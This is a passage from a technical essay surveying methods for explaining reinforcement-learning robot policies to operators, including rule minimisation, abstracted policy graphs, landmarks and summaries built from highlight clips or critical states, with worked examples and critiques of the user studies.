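The second possibility is easy to reproduce with the invented robot. Suppose staff always stop the belt when it is empty and never stop it with a part in view. The log then contains only two of the four rows. In one, there is a part on a moving belt and the robot inspects. In the other, there is no part, the belt is stopped and the robot waits.

The formula depends on how the program treats the other two rows. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) adapts the method to teams of robots. Its pseudocode passes the minimiser one list of combinations that the formula must cover and another of those it must exclude. Combinations that never occurred are on neither list. Software for the Quine–McCluskey method commonly treats these as "don't-cares", as the documentation of one program on docs.rs explains.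 The program may count a don't-care as covered or excluded, whichever makes the formula shorter.

| Treatment of the missing rows | Resulting rule | Moving belt, no part | Stopped belt, part in view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't-care, first solution | I inspect when a part is in view | Wait | Inspect |
| Don't-care, second solution | I inspect when the belt is moving | Inspect | Wait |
| Count as "does not inspect" | I inspect when a part is in view and the belt is moving | Wait | Wait |
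| What the robot really does | | Wait | Inspect |

The first two rules are equally short and both have a fidelity of 100% on the log. The data give no reason to prefer either, so the choice may depend on the order in which the programmer listed the predicates. The second rule is wrong in both of the missing situations. The drilling cell's warning lamp had the same problem, since it matched the presence of a person only while the sensor worked.

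Counting unseen combinations as exclusions makes the rule more conservative, but it is still wrong about the part on the stopped belt. No way of treating the gaps will be right for every policy, because the log does not show what the policy does in those situations. Someone has to run the policy in them, in a simulator or on a real belt, to find out. Until then, an accurate description would list them as untried.

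Don't-cares are legitimate for the many predicate combinations that are impossible, such as a robot being in two grid cells at once, because it doesn't matter what a rule implies about those. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) use the same freedom to shrink diagrams of a controller's decisions in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*. Their controller lists its permitted actions state by state, so a gap may stand for a state that the system can never reach. In a log, however, impossible combinations can't be distinguished from ones that haven't happened yet. The 250 observed actions in the delivery case cover at most 250 of the 512 combinations, so the minimiser can choose the output for at least 262. Most of those may well be impossible, but the operator most needs forecasts for the possible ones.

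### Rules that overstate and understate

A rule overstates when it predicts an action that the robot does not take (a false positive), and understates when the robot takes the action in a state that the rule does not cover (a false negative). The rule "I inspect when the belt is moving" makes both errors, because the robot does not inspect an empty moving belt but does inspect a part on a stopped one.

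McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) measured the first kind of error in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation*. They trained an agent to cross a small simulated grid without stepping into lava, then ran it 1,500 times in new grids. A program used records of what lay in the six cells in front of the agent to learn short rules that trade some accuracy for simplicity. The rule that the agent turns when a wall is ahead was right in only 58% of the cases it covered, compared with 99% for the rule that it turns when lava is ahead.

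For an operator, the remaining 1% matters more than all the errors about walls. The agent could only turn or move forward, so in that 1% of cases it walked into the lava. The rule had excellent fidelity but left out the behaviour an operator would want to be warned about.

Overall accuracy can be misleading too. The rules for turning classified 80% of steps correctly, which McCarthy and colleagues take as a sign that the agent followed consistent rules. They also report an F1 score of 62%, which combines false positives and false negatives and ignores steps where the rules correctly predicted no turn. Together these figures imply that about 16% of all steps were correctly predicted turns and 20% were errors, so much of the accuracy came from the many steps on which the agent went straight.

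McCarthy and colleagues suggest feeding rules like the one about lava back to the agent as constraints. If the software blocks every forward step into lava, the agent can no longer break the rule "it turns when lava is ahead", so the rule becomes reliable. This changes the robot to fit its description, which may be the better course for a few critical rules.

Predicates that are too coarse can cause errors even when the log is good. In CartPole, "the pole is leaning right" is true at one degree and at ten, but a network may push the cart differently in the two cases. If both actions occur within one combination of predicates, no formula using only those predicates can be right about every state in that combination. Adding a finer predicate, such as "leaning by more than five degrees", could separate the two cases but would double the number of combinations.

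Whether overstatement or understatement is worse depends on the wording of the rule as well as on the operator's decision. For the picker who walks behind the warehouse robot, overstatement is the dangerous error in the rule "the arm stays still when someone is behind the robot", while understatement is the dangerous error in the rule "the arm swings out when the crate is stuck".

### The cost of predicates and short formulas

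Someone has to choose the predicates, and that choice limits what the rules can describe. If nobody at the drilling cell writes a predicate for the warning lamp, the description of Policy B will be "I slow down when a person is in the cell", and more data will not correct it. Han and colleagues class the 2017 annotations as a manual method, and note that manual methods can work well but take a lot of time and do not generalise easily. They also advise developers to keep the wording independent of the code, since the readers will not have seen it.

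Adding extra predicates as a precaution greatly increases the computation needed for exact minimisation. Each predicate can be true, false or absent in a condition, so n predicates allow 3ⁿ conditions. The six predicates of the inspection case allow 729, and CartPole's ten allow 59,049. Thirty would allow about 200 trillion. Hayes later made this criticism with Tabrez and Leonard. In *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (2021), they call the 2017 solution exponential in memory and running time, which rules it out for most real problems.

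Even the shortest possible formula can be too long to read. An extreme example is a policy that acts whenever an odd number of its six predicates are true. It has 32 target combinations, and no two of them differ in only one predicate, so none can be merged and the description needs 32 separate conditions. When a description grows too long, the 2017 system replies "too many contexts to describe". This is better than reading out 32 conditions, and the operator learns from it that the behaviour has no simple description in the available vocabulary. But the operator still has to decide whether to walk past the robot without a description of when it will act.

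One way out is to accept a less exact description. Tabrez and colleagues replace the exact minimisation with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. Each predicate j, which can combine several simpler ones, has a cost cⱼ, for example the length of its wording, and xⱼ is 1 if the description uses it and 0 if not. The program looks for the choice that minimises

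Σⱼ cⱼxⱼ + L · (overlap with the desired route)

on condition that the chosen predicates cover every target state. L is a large penalty. Their application is the reverse of describing a robot's own policy, since the system tells other agents, such as people leaving a burning building, what they have got wrong about their surroundings. In one example it announces that the centre hallway is on fire, although parts of the hallway are not. The overstatement does no harm because the best escape route goes elsewhere.

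A robot's description of itself could be similarly imprecise wherever the error would not change what the operator does. That requires knowing the operator's decisions beforehand. An operator may also remember the description and later apply it to a different decision, a risk that the evacuation example avoids.

### Whether people can predict with the sentences

Boggess and colleagues later ran the missing test with people, for teams of robots. They compared a plain adaptation of the 2017 method with a version that filters out irrelevant robots and predicates, using information from the designers about which tasks need cooperation. In a simulated rescue with four robots, the plain version had not answered a "when" question after an hour, while the filtered version took 0.031 seconds.

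The plain version's sentences were also poor. Its answer to the question of when a drone rescues a victim was that the drone does so when it detects the victim and a certain ground robot either does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer omits the need for a ground robot to help. Such irrelevant conditions could easily arise from coincidences in the log.

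In the study, 116 people read explanations and answered questions about what the robots would do on a map. They averaged 2.3 out of 6 with the plain version and 5.2 with the filtered one. If all the questions had the same format as the published samples, random guessing would have scored about 2.4, so the plain version was no help. The result shows that a logically correct summary of a log can be useless to its readers, and that the remedy here was more human knowledge about the task. The original system might still work with a single robot and a few well-chosen predicates. The participants also had the explanation in front of them as they answered, which a picker in an aisle would not.

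In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) moved on to robots that act independently. Because these robots share no clock, it is often unclear from their logs which of two tasks came first. The new method therefore separates conditions that must hold from those that may be necessary. For example, task A must come before task C, and task B may have to. For all three forms of question, twenty-one people predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these explanations than with a baseline built on the 2017 method, and they did not take longer.

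The 2025 method uses "may" for uncertain order, but the word would also suit combinations that the log lacks. Overusing it can leave a reader with very little to predict from. In the largest simulated warehouse, with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the explanations used "may" rather than "must".

### Learning the predicates and the rules

Much of the later work tries to reduce the manual labour. Decision trees, which sort states through a series of yes-or-no tests, set thresholds such as "distance below 0.4 metres" automatically. *Why?* (2021) answers why, why-not and when questions with rules read off the branches of such a tree. Chakraborty and colleagues collect the predicates from a finished tree and merge repeated branches, producing a diagram that was no larger than the tree in half of their cases. They measure explainability by size, on the principle that the smallest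 explanation is the best, so how well people understand the diagrams remains open.

Learned rules may cover common situations but miss important ones. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (2021) summarised an agent that plays a Mario game in ten rules, based on 50 recorded runs. The rules readably described the agent's habits, mostly about empty spaces, bricks and red coins, but led to low rewards when used to control the game. Running a summary as a controller is a useful check because an error in a rarely visited state can end a run while barely affecting average fidelity to the agent.

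Predicates that a program invents also need names. *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learned block-stacking rules that use predicates called pred1 to pred4. A patient reader can work out that pred2 is true of a block that rests on the floor, but pred4 depends on both pred1 and pred2, and an operator would have to work out all of them to understand the rule for moving a block.

Vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, can propose predicates that already have names. *ExoPredicator* (2025) prompts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a recorded run and asks for a small set of essential new concepts, from which the robot selects as it learns. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) and *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) belong to the same line of research. This could matter considerably for VLAs, whose camera input has no "part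 detected" variable for a programmer to annotate. But the predicates in *ExoPredicator* are meant to help a robot plan, and a concept that helps a planner may mean nothing to an operator. The work also simplifies the perception problem. On a real belt, a "part in view" predicate that misreads one image in twenty would put wrong rows in the log before any minimisation began.

There is some evidence that people benefit from concepts a program has discovered. In *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021), participants had to work out how an agent in a Zelda-like game would get from one situation to another. They were faster and more often correct when given descriptions of the agent's discovered capabilities than when given descriptions of its low-level actions, such as button presses. The study did not compare the discovered capabilities with predicates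 an expert had chosen.

The most recent alternative is to use the rules themselves as the policy. *Learning Structured Robot Policies from Vision-Language Models via Synthetic Neuro-Symbolic Supervision* (2026) trains a vision-language model to write behaviour trees, branching plans of conditions and actions that the robot executes directly. The training data was entirely synthetic, and the resulting trees worked on several real robot arms. Because the operator reads the same tree that the robot runs, minimisation can no longer drop a condition from the plan. The operator still has to predict whether the robot will judge each condition correctly from its cameras, and how the arm will move during each action.

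## Drawing the policy as a graph of abstract states

A rule gives the robot's action in a situation but not what happens afterwards. A supervisor who knows that a robot waits at a busy crossing still can't tell whether it usually gets across or ends up calling for help. A graph also shows what is likely to happen next. Each node is an abstract state, and each arrow shows the chance that the robot, following its policy, moves from one node to the next.

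In an invented example, the warehouse robot carries crates over a crossing, and its graph has four nodes. A is "in the aisle", B is "at the crossing", C is "stopped and calling the supervisor" and D is "at the packing station". A trip ends at C or D.

| From | To | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 0.9 |
| A | C | 0.1 |
| B | C | 0.2 |
| B | D | 0.8 |

A robot in the aisle can reach C directly or through B, so its chance of calling the supervisor within two steps is

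0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

The arrow from A to C, taken alone, suggests one call in ten trips. The whole graph predicts almost three.

### Building an Abstracted Policy Graph

Topin and Veloso introduced Abstracted Policy Graphs in 2019. Their method requires the trained policy, its estimate of the total future reward from each state (the state's value) and a set of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Reinforcement learning usually produces all three.

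The program first discards any transition in which the robot, still learning, did something the finished policy would not do. It sorts the rest by action, so that states where the robot drives on and states where it waits start in separate groups. It then splits the groups by the features that matter most to the policy. The features work like predicates, and the importance of a feature within a group is the size of

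(average value without the feature − average value with it) × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of the group's states that have the feature.

Suppose half of the "drive on" states have a person at the crossing, and those states have an average value of 2, compared with 8 for the others. The importance of that feature is 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the warehouse lights are on in half of the states but change the average value by only 0.2, their importance is 0.1. The program therefore splits the group by whether a person is at the crossing rather than by the lights. It keeps splitting the group with the most important feature until no feature's importance exceeds a threshold. Topin and Veloso set the threshold at the smallest gap in value between the best action and the second best.

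The program calculates the arrows by counting transitions between groups. If 360 of the 1,800 transitions that start in group B lead to group C, the arrow from B to C has a probability of 0.2. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next node depends only on the current node.

The splits also define each node exactly. In the test world, an agent made items out of other items. One node covered every state in which the agent held items 2 and 3, and in those states it always made item 1. Making item 1 required items 2 and 3, so a person could check that the agent behaved sensibly.

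Grouping states by value can merge states with different futures because, as Topin and Veloso themselves complain, value estimates hide the sequence of events. A state that leads to a detour past the loading bay could have the same value as one that leads to a short wait at the crossing. If the robot's next action in both is "drive on", no feature that separates them will look important, and they will share a node. The method accepts other measures of similarity, but comparing all the possible futures directly often takes too much computation.

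### When grouping breaks a forecast

The figure of 0.28 rests on the assumption that all robots at the crossing are alike, wherever they came from. Suppose the log contains 1,000 trips from the aisle and 900 that start at B, from a charging dock beside the crossing. A pillar hides part of the crossing from robots leaving the dock.

| Robots at B | Visits | Went on to C | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
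| From the aisle (A) | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| From the dock | 900 | 360 | 40% |
| All | 1,800 | 360 | 20% |

Every arrow is still correct as an average, but robots that enter B from A never go on to C. The true chance that a robot in the aisle will call the supervisor is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10, about a third of the forecast. A robot that enters B from the dock has a 0.4 chance of calling, twice the value on the arrow. If all 360 calls had come from aisle robots instead, the arrows would be the same, but the true chance for a robot in A would be 0.46.

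Measuring fidelity on actions would not reveal the problem, because the robot drives on at B whether it came from the aisle or the dock. The graph could match its actions perfectly and still give a bad forecast of where it ends up. Splitting B into "at the crossing from the aisle" and "at the crossing from the dock" would correct the forecast but add a fifth node. Topin and Veloso's program would probably make this split if a feature recorded the robot's heading, since calls for help should lower the value. Without such a feature, the program could not separate the two cases.

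Topin and Veloso tested how much this kind of error matters in worlds with 32,768 states by comparing the graph's forecast of the agent's actions several steps ahead with the true probabilities. The forecasts were consistently correct when each action always had the same result, but when results varied by chance, accuracy fell steadily but never sharply with each further step. They built the graphs from samples half as large as the set of states in which the agent had to act. A real robot's log will cover a far smaller part of what could happen.

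### Size against fidelity

A graph with one node for every state would have no grouping errors but would be too large to read. Merging states makes the graph easier to read, but merging them all into one node would make it useless. Topin and Veloso's graphs stayed small when the test world grew from 32 states to more than a billion, apparently because graph size depended mostly on how many actions the task took. The test world suits their method because most of its features are irrelevant at any given moment.

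McCalmone, Le and colleagues (2022), in *CAPS*, made the trade explicit. CAPS records at most 500 steps of the policy and mixes in artificial data points scattered evenly over the same range. A decision tree learns to tell the real points from the artificial ones, and in doing so marks out the regions where real states cluster. These clusters become the nodes. Cutting the tree near its root gives a few broad nodes, and cutting it further down gives many narrow ones. CAPS chooses the height that minimises

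value error + uncertainty about the action + α × number of nodes

The value error compares each node's average value with the value implied by the arrows leaving it. The uncertainty is zero if the robot always takes the same action within a node. Both tend to fall as the graph grows, and α is the penalty for each extra node.

CAPS cuts the whole tree at one height, so it can't add detail in one part of the graph and reduce it in another. This may not suit an operator. A picker who walks behind the warehouse robot needs fine distinctions between the states in which its arm is inside a shelf, but could manage with a single node for all the driving.

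In a fidelity test, CAPS matched or beat two older graph methods on four of five small simulated tasks. The exception was a grid world so predictable that Topin and Veloso's method could in effect memorise the action for each state.

The limit of 500 steps keeps data collection short, but a rare event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at each step has about a 61% chance of never appearing in the sample. The CAPS graph for CartPole, the pole-balancing exercise, has no node for a fallen pole because the pole did not fall during the recording. An operator could easily take the missing node to mean that the pole cannot fall.

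A more demanding test is to let the graph control the robot. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues, 2024) does this in the video game Overcooked, where two agents share a kitchen and deliver soups. The paper describes each state with up to ten predicates and builds graphs from 1,500 recorded games per kitchen. New agents that picked actions from the graph at random, in the recorded proportions, behaved consistently like the originals. When they always picked the most frequent action instead, they outscored the originals in two kitchens and could not function properly in a third. An operator who follows only the most likely arrow through a graph therefore risks mispredicting the robot, even where scores improved, because an agent that outscores the original also behaves differently from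 it.

The choice of predicates also mattered. In a kitchen where neither agent could make soup alone, the graph worked well only with a predicate for the partner's location. But extra predicates made the graphs much larger. In one kitchen, describing the partner as well as the agent increased the graph from 2,663 to 8,566 nodes. Nobody can read a drawing of that size, so Domènech i Vila and colleagues use programs to answer questions from the graph.

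Matching the robot's success rate is not enough either, because someone standing beside the robot would care more about how it moves. In an earlier CartPole test they recount, the original policy kept the pole up in 78.65% of runs and its graph in 78.16%, but the correlation between their cart movements was only 0.26.

### Finding the right node

To use a graph, a person has to know which node matches the current situation. CAPS labels its nodes with predicates that people supply, and includes a predicate if it is true in more than a set share of the node's states. Hayes and Shah's method requires a predicate to be true in all of them and often produces no description. The looser standard in CAPS makes a label far more likely, but the label will not fit some of the node's states. Labels can also be vague, such as a CartPole label that includes the words "cart is either moving left or right".

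McCalmone and colleagues tested the graphs with online workers, using a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley. The engine is too weak to push the car straight up, so the car must roll back and forth to gain speed. Each worker saw a picture of the car and a graph, and picked the node that matched the picture. The researchers then revealed the correct node and asked the worker to predict the car's next action. The comparison groups got a graph from Topin and Veloso's method, a graph from a 2016 method by Tom Zahavy and colleagues that illustrates its nodes with pictures, or no graph.

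| Display | Answers | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% correct answers for CAPS and 10% for the next best method. Those figures cover only the 20 workers in each group who took the longest, so they represent 16 correct answers against 2. Across all answers, the gap is still large, at 70% against 16%. The paper reports 120 workers, but the answers add up to 163, the figure given in the journal version, *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023).

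Much of the gap may come from the labels. Neither competing graph had text, and workers with Topin and Veloso's graph found the right node only once in 39 attempts. A fairer comparison would put the same labels on all three graphs. Workers without a graph did worse than random guessing among the car's three actions, probably because most of them expected the car to drive straight for the goal. The graph therefore corrected a specific misunderstanding, and it might help less with a robot whose behaviour is less surprising.

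Of the 36 workers who found the right node in the CAPS graph, 32 also gave the right action, so finding the node was the harder part. Software could highlight the current node while a robot runs, but an operator thinking about a situation that has not happened yet would have to find the matching node unaided.

The workers predicted only the next action, which they could also have done with a good set of rules. The study therefore provides no evidence that people can use a graph to predict a sequence of actions. Liu and colleagues came closer by labelling each node with the expected number of steps to the goal and the chance of failure. When they asked students how many steps the agent would take to finish, 80% answered correctly for the car and 61% for a simpler grid world, but the graph already displayed the expected number of steps. Both labels are also averages over the states in a node,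 so a node with a 5% chance of failure could contain a few states in which failure is almost certain.

### Landmarks

Another way to shorten a graph is to keep only what all successful runs have in common. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy landmark as a fact that becomes true at some point in every run of the policy from the start to the goal. In its example, a digital assistant plans a trip to a flight and has to allow for traffic and delays. The full policy has many branches, but the summary is a list of waypoints: the station, the airport shuttle, the airport, the gate and the plane. If a policy always used a taxi, being in one would be a landmark of that policy, even though the traveller could reach the flight in other ways.

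The program finds landmarks by turning the policy into a planning problem and looking for facts that every possible plan requires. Every landmark it reports is guaranteed to be genuine, though the compact version tested can miss some. The summaries were short. In one set of benchmark problems, the policies could reach 3,973 states on average but had only about six landmarks.

Sreedharan and colleagues also checked whether people naturally summarise policies this way. After exclusions, they had 41 participants. Each chose four facts for a summary from a list of 13, five or six of which were landmarks. Landmarks made up 76% of their choices, compared with the 38% to 46% expected from random picks. People evidently see landmarks as natural subgoals, but the study did not test whether they can use them to make predictions.

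The main drawback for an operator is that landmarks describe only the runs that reach the goal. In the warehouse graph, every trip from the aisle to the packing station passes through the crossing, so the landmark summary is "crossing, then packing station". This is correct but omits the 28% of trips that, according to the graph, will end with a call to the supervisor. The method also needs a list of the states that the policy can reach and a model of what each action can lead to, neither of which usually comes with a policy trained on camera images.

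### Teams of robots

The number of possible joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues built a graph of this kind for four simulated rescue robots, and it had 732 nodes and 5,048 arrows. Their summary keeps only the most probable path from the start to the goal. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities on its arrows. If each arrow has a length of −log(probability), the most probable path is also the shortest, so standard route-finding software can find it. A chart then shows which robots complete which task at each stage.

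In the study, which had 116 participants, people answered an average of 1.8 of two questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same path. One published sample question was which robots are needed to remove an obstacle, and a reader can look that up in the chart. The result therefore mainly shows that a chart is easier to read than an animation, and is weaker evidence that it helps people forecast what the robots will do.

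Even the most probable path may be fairly unlikely. In the warehouse graph, the path from A through B to D has a probability of 0.72. But a path of ten arrows, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.35, so the team would usually do something else.

In November 2025, Boggess and colleagues published a different kind of summary for robots that act independently. Each node is a task, labelled with the robots that completed it, and arrows connect tasks only where their order is certain. If one robot moves a shelf and then helps lift a crate, while another sweeps the floor and then helps lift the same crate, arrows lead from moving the shelf and sweeping the floor to lifting the crate. No arrow connects moving the shelf and sweeping the floor, because their order is unknown.

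The paper proves that each diagram is a correct and complete account of the run it came from, but the next run may differ. With nine robots and seven tasks, the diagrams averaged 8 nodes, compared with 534 for a baseline adapted from CAPS. However, each diagram covered one run while the baseline covered 100, and those 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams.

To convey this variety, the display in their user study showed the three most frequent plans and how often each occurred, along with a table of which robots did which tasks and a list of rules about task order. The baseline showed each robot's most likely sequence separately, and those sequences do not necessarily add up to the team's most likely plan. Twenty people answered six questions with each display. The questions were about whether certain robots could complete a task, which robots were most likely to, and whether one task always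 had to come before another. They are closer to a forecast than the questions in the 2022 study. Participants averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new display and 3.1 with the baseline.

### Physical robots and camera images

All of these experiments used simulations, games or planning problems rather than physical robots, and none of the newer methods built its nodes from camera images. Zahavy and colleagues had earlier grouped the states of Atari games, which an agent sees as screen images, but McCalmone and colleagues criticise that method for the amount of manual feature design it needs.

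Camera images are hard to group directly into abstract states. The simulated car's state consists of two numbers, position and speed, while a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers. Splitting states by the brightness of a single pixel would produce meaningless nodes. Software that extracts predicates from images could help, but each misread image could add a false arrow to the graph.

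Liu and colleagues found tasks with continuous actions harder to explain. This is a problem for robot arms, because a joint can move by any amount and the graph would need an arrow for each amount. Sorting the movements into ranges makes the graph readable but discards detail that may matter to someone standing nearby. Topin and Veloso's method and CAPS also rely on value estimates, which policies trained on demonstrations usually lack. A graph built from predicates and logs, as in the Overcooked study, doesn't need value estimates, so it might be the easiest to adapt to a VLA. However, the game software in that study supplied the exact position of every object.

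A physical robot also produces data slowly. Estimating the 0.1 probability on the arrow from A to C to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 860 recorded trips from the aisle. Any update that changed how the robot behaves there would require a new set of recordings.

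## Choosing which examples of behaviour to show

A video of the robot at work needs no predicates or nodes, so camera images don't have to be turned into abstract states. Its main drawback is the time it takes to watch. A warehouse robot produces far more footage in a week than any supervisor will view, so someone has to choose a few rollouts or short clips.

Randomly chosen clips mostly show routine behaviour. Suppose, for illustration, that one clip in a hundred shows a crate jamming while the robot's arm is inside a shelf. Five random clips would have about a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of containing no jam, and a supervisor would have to watch about 300 clips for a 95% chance of seeing one. A program that searches for such moments can include a clip of a jam among the first five.

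Selecting examples also distorts how often a behaviour seems to occur. A supervisor who watches five jams in a row may conclude that the robot jams constantly, so each clip should have a caption stating how often the behaviour occurs, such as "about 1 lift in 100".

### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, count a state as important if a wrong action there would cost a lot of future reward. They measure this by the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

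I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The program runs the policy in a simulator, calculates the importance of the state, I(s), at every step, and keeps a short list of clips. When the list is full, a clip of a new state replaces the clip of the least important state only if the new state is more important. In the experiments, the list held five clips chosen from 50 simulated games. Each clip was 40 states long and ended ten states after the important one.

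The five most important moments may be nearly identical. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar state on the list, so a less important but unusual state can stay on the list. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also selects for variety, by choosing clips that are as far apart as possible. It reports that viewers sometimes could not tell which part of a clip was the highlight, a problem that an on-screen marker might solve.

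Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three agents that play Pacman. The agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched clips of two agents and chose one to play on their behalf. They received a small bonus if they picked the better one.

In the first experiment, which had 40 participants, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. The opening clips were misleading because the best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and some participants expected it to die soon. A supervisor who gets to know a robot by watching its first half-hour is relying on the same kind of sample.

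In the second experiment, with 48 participants, the variant improved choices between the two weaker agents, which was the hardest comparison, but made no significant difference to the other two comparisons.

Picking the better of two agents is easier than predicting what either will do, and clips in which the agents act differently might make picking easier still. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested whether people could work out what each agent valued most, which is closer to prediction. HIGHLIGHTS helped them in Pacman, one of the two environments tested. Bar charts that split each Q-value into its sources, such as eating pills or dying, helped more. HIGHLIGHTS remains a standard baseline, used for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), a study of written summaries.

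### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, propose two tests for whether a state is critical. The first uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices over the available actions. A state is critical if

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s) < t

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and t is a threshold. The entropy is zero if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all of them equally often.

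The second test compares the best Q-value with the average over all the actions, whose number is |A|:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

This is roughly what the robot would lose by acting at random for one step.

The entropy test doesn't need Q-values, but it works only if the policy acts randomly where the choice hardly matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, which makes every state look critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that also rewards randomness. They still found Q-values more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the simulator to raise its entropy.

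To avoid showing near-duplicates, they recorded 10,000 steps, kept the most critical 10% of states, and grouped them into ten clusters by the network's internal activity. Viewers saw the most critical state from each cluster.

### Three driving states

An invented self-driving car has three possible actions. Its Q-values in three states are:

| State | Brake | Keep speed | Swerve left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
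| Car ahead brakes hard, left lane occupied | 8 | −10 | −7 |
| Clear road, barrier on the left | 8 | 10 | −12 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb between parked cars | 8 | 9 | 4 |

The next table applies the selection rules to these values. It also includes the gap between the best and second-best Q-values, which *I Don't Think So* uses in a later variant of HIGHLIGHTS. The entropy column assumes that the car picks each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/2). Three equally likely actions would have an entropy of 1.58 bits.

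| State | Best − worst | Best − mean | Best − second best | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car ahead brakes hard | 18 | 11 | 15 | 0.01 |
| Clear road, barrier | 22 | 8 | 2 | 0.84 |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.19 |

The original HIGHLIGHTS rule ranks the clear road first, although the viewer would see only a car driving straight on. The state scores highly only because swerving into the barrier would be disastrous, and in much of ordinary driving at least one possible action would be disastrous. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness, which gets worse as the number of actions grows.

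The other three rules put the braking car first. The second-best gap separates the braking car from the clear road most clearly, but it would fail if braking and swerving were equally good ways to avoid a crash and keeping speed were fatal, because the gap would then be zero.

All four rules rank the pedestrian last, because the car's Q-values differ little between braking and driving on.

### Whether people take control at the right time

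Huang and colleagues had two uses in mind for critical states. A person could refuse to deploy a policy whose critical states look wrong. If they did deploy it, the critical states would help them judge when to take control.

Their first study used Pong, a game in which each side moves a paddle to return a ball. The researchers made sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one fault, and studied 72 people in six groups. One group saw a correct set, one saw a set with a wrong action, and one saw a set with a critical state missing. Two groups each saw a different set that included an unimportant state. The last group saw no states and was told only that the policy wins 95% of the time.

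Seeing a wrong action sharply reduced people's trust, their willingness to deploy the policy and their belief that it could manage without help. Omitting a critical state or including an unimportant one did not significantly change any of these ratings. People in these two groups tended to say they would take over in particular situations more often than those who saw the correct set, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11).

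Almost half of the people who had seen examples of the policy acting correctly would still have taken control in a similar critical situation. This does no harm in a game, but a supervisor with twelve robots cannot reasonably take over every time one approaches a crossing.

The main study tested two trained neural networks that steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. The better one, trained for 10,000 iterations, crashed about once every 700 steps, and the weaker one, trained for 3,000, crashed about once every 640. The rates are close because the car could only steer, which made some crashes unavoidable. However, the weaker network failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle, and nobody could tell this from the crash rates alone.

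Sixty people, split into three groups, each judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw each policy's behaviour in random states, and the third watched a one-minute rollout of each. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine traffic situations, seven of them critical.

People who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference between the policies. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly, so the examples had a clearer effect on people's decisions about intervening than on their stated trust.

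The group that saw critical states was also less inclined than the others to take control of either policy. Huang and colleagues treat this as greater trust. For the weaker policy, this reluctance could be harmful, since that policy fails in at least two of the seven critical situations. The statistical tests combine all seven, so they cannot show whether people intervened in the right ones.

### The policy's blind spot

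If the pedestrian in the table is about to step into the road, the true value of keeping speed is −10, although the policy estimates it at 9. With the true value, the gap between the best and worst actions would be 18, the same as for the car braking ahead. But the selection program uses the same wrong estimate that makes the car drive on, so the gap stays at 5 and the program fills the summary with other states, leaving this clip out.

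A summary can still reveal other mistakes. If the Q-values correctly mark a state as important but rank the wrong action highest, the clip will show that action, and the Pong participants reacted strongly to this kind of error. The dangerous case is a state that the policy wrongly rates as unimportant.

Selecting for variety does not reliably solve the problem. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV might keep the pedestrian at the kerb if nothing similar were on the list. But the most similar state would probably be a pedestrian on a marked crossing, where the car correctly brakes, and that state would have a much larger gap. The viewer would then see only the car stopping for a pedestrian, which is worse than seeing no pedestrians at all. The critical-state method clusters the states only after discarding 90% of them, so clustering cannot recover the pedestrian at the kerb.

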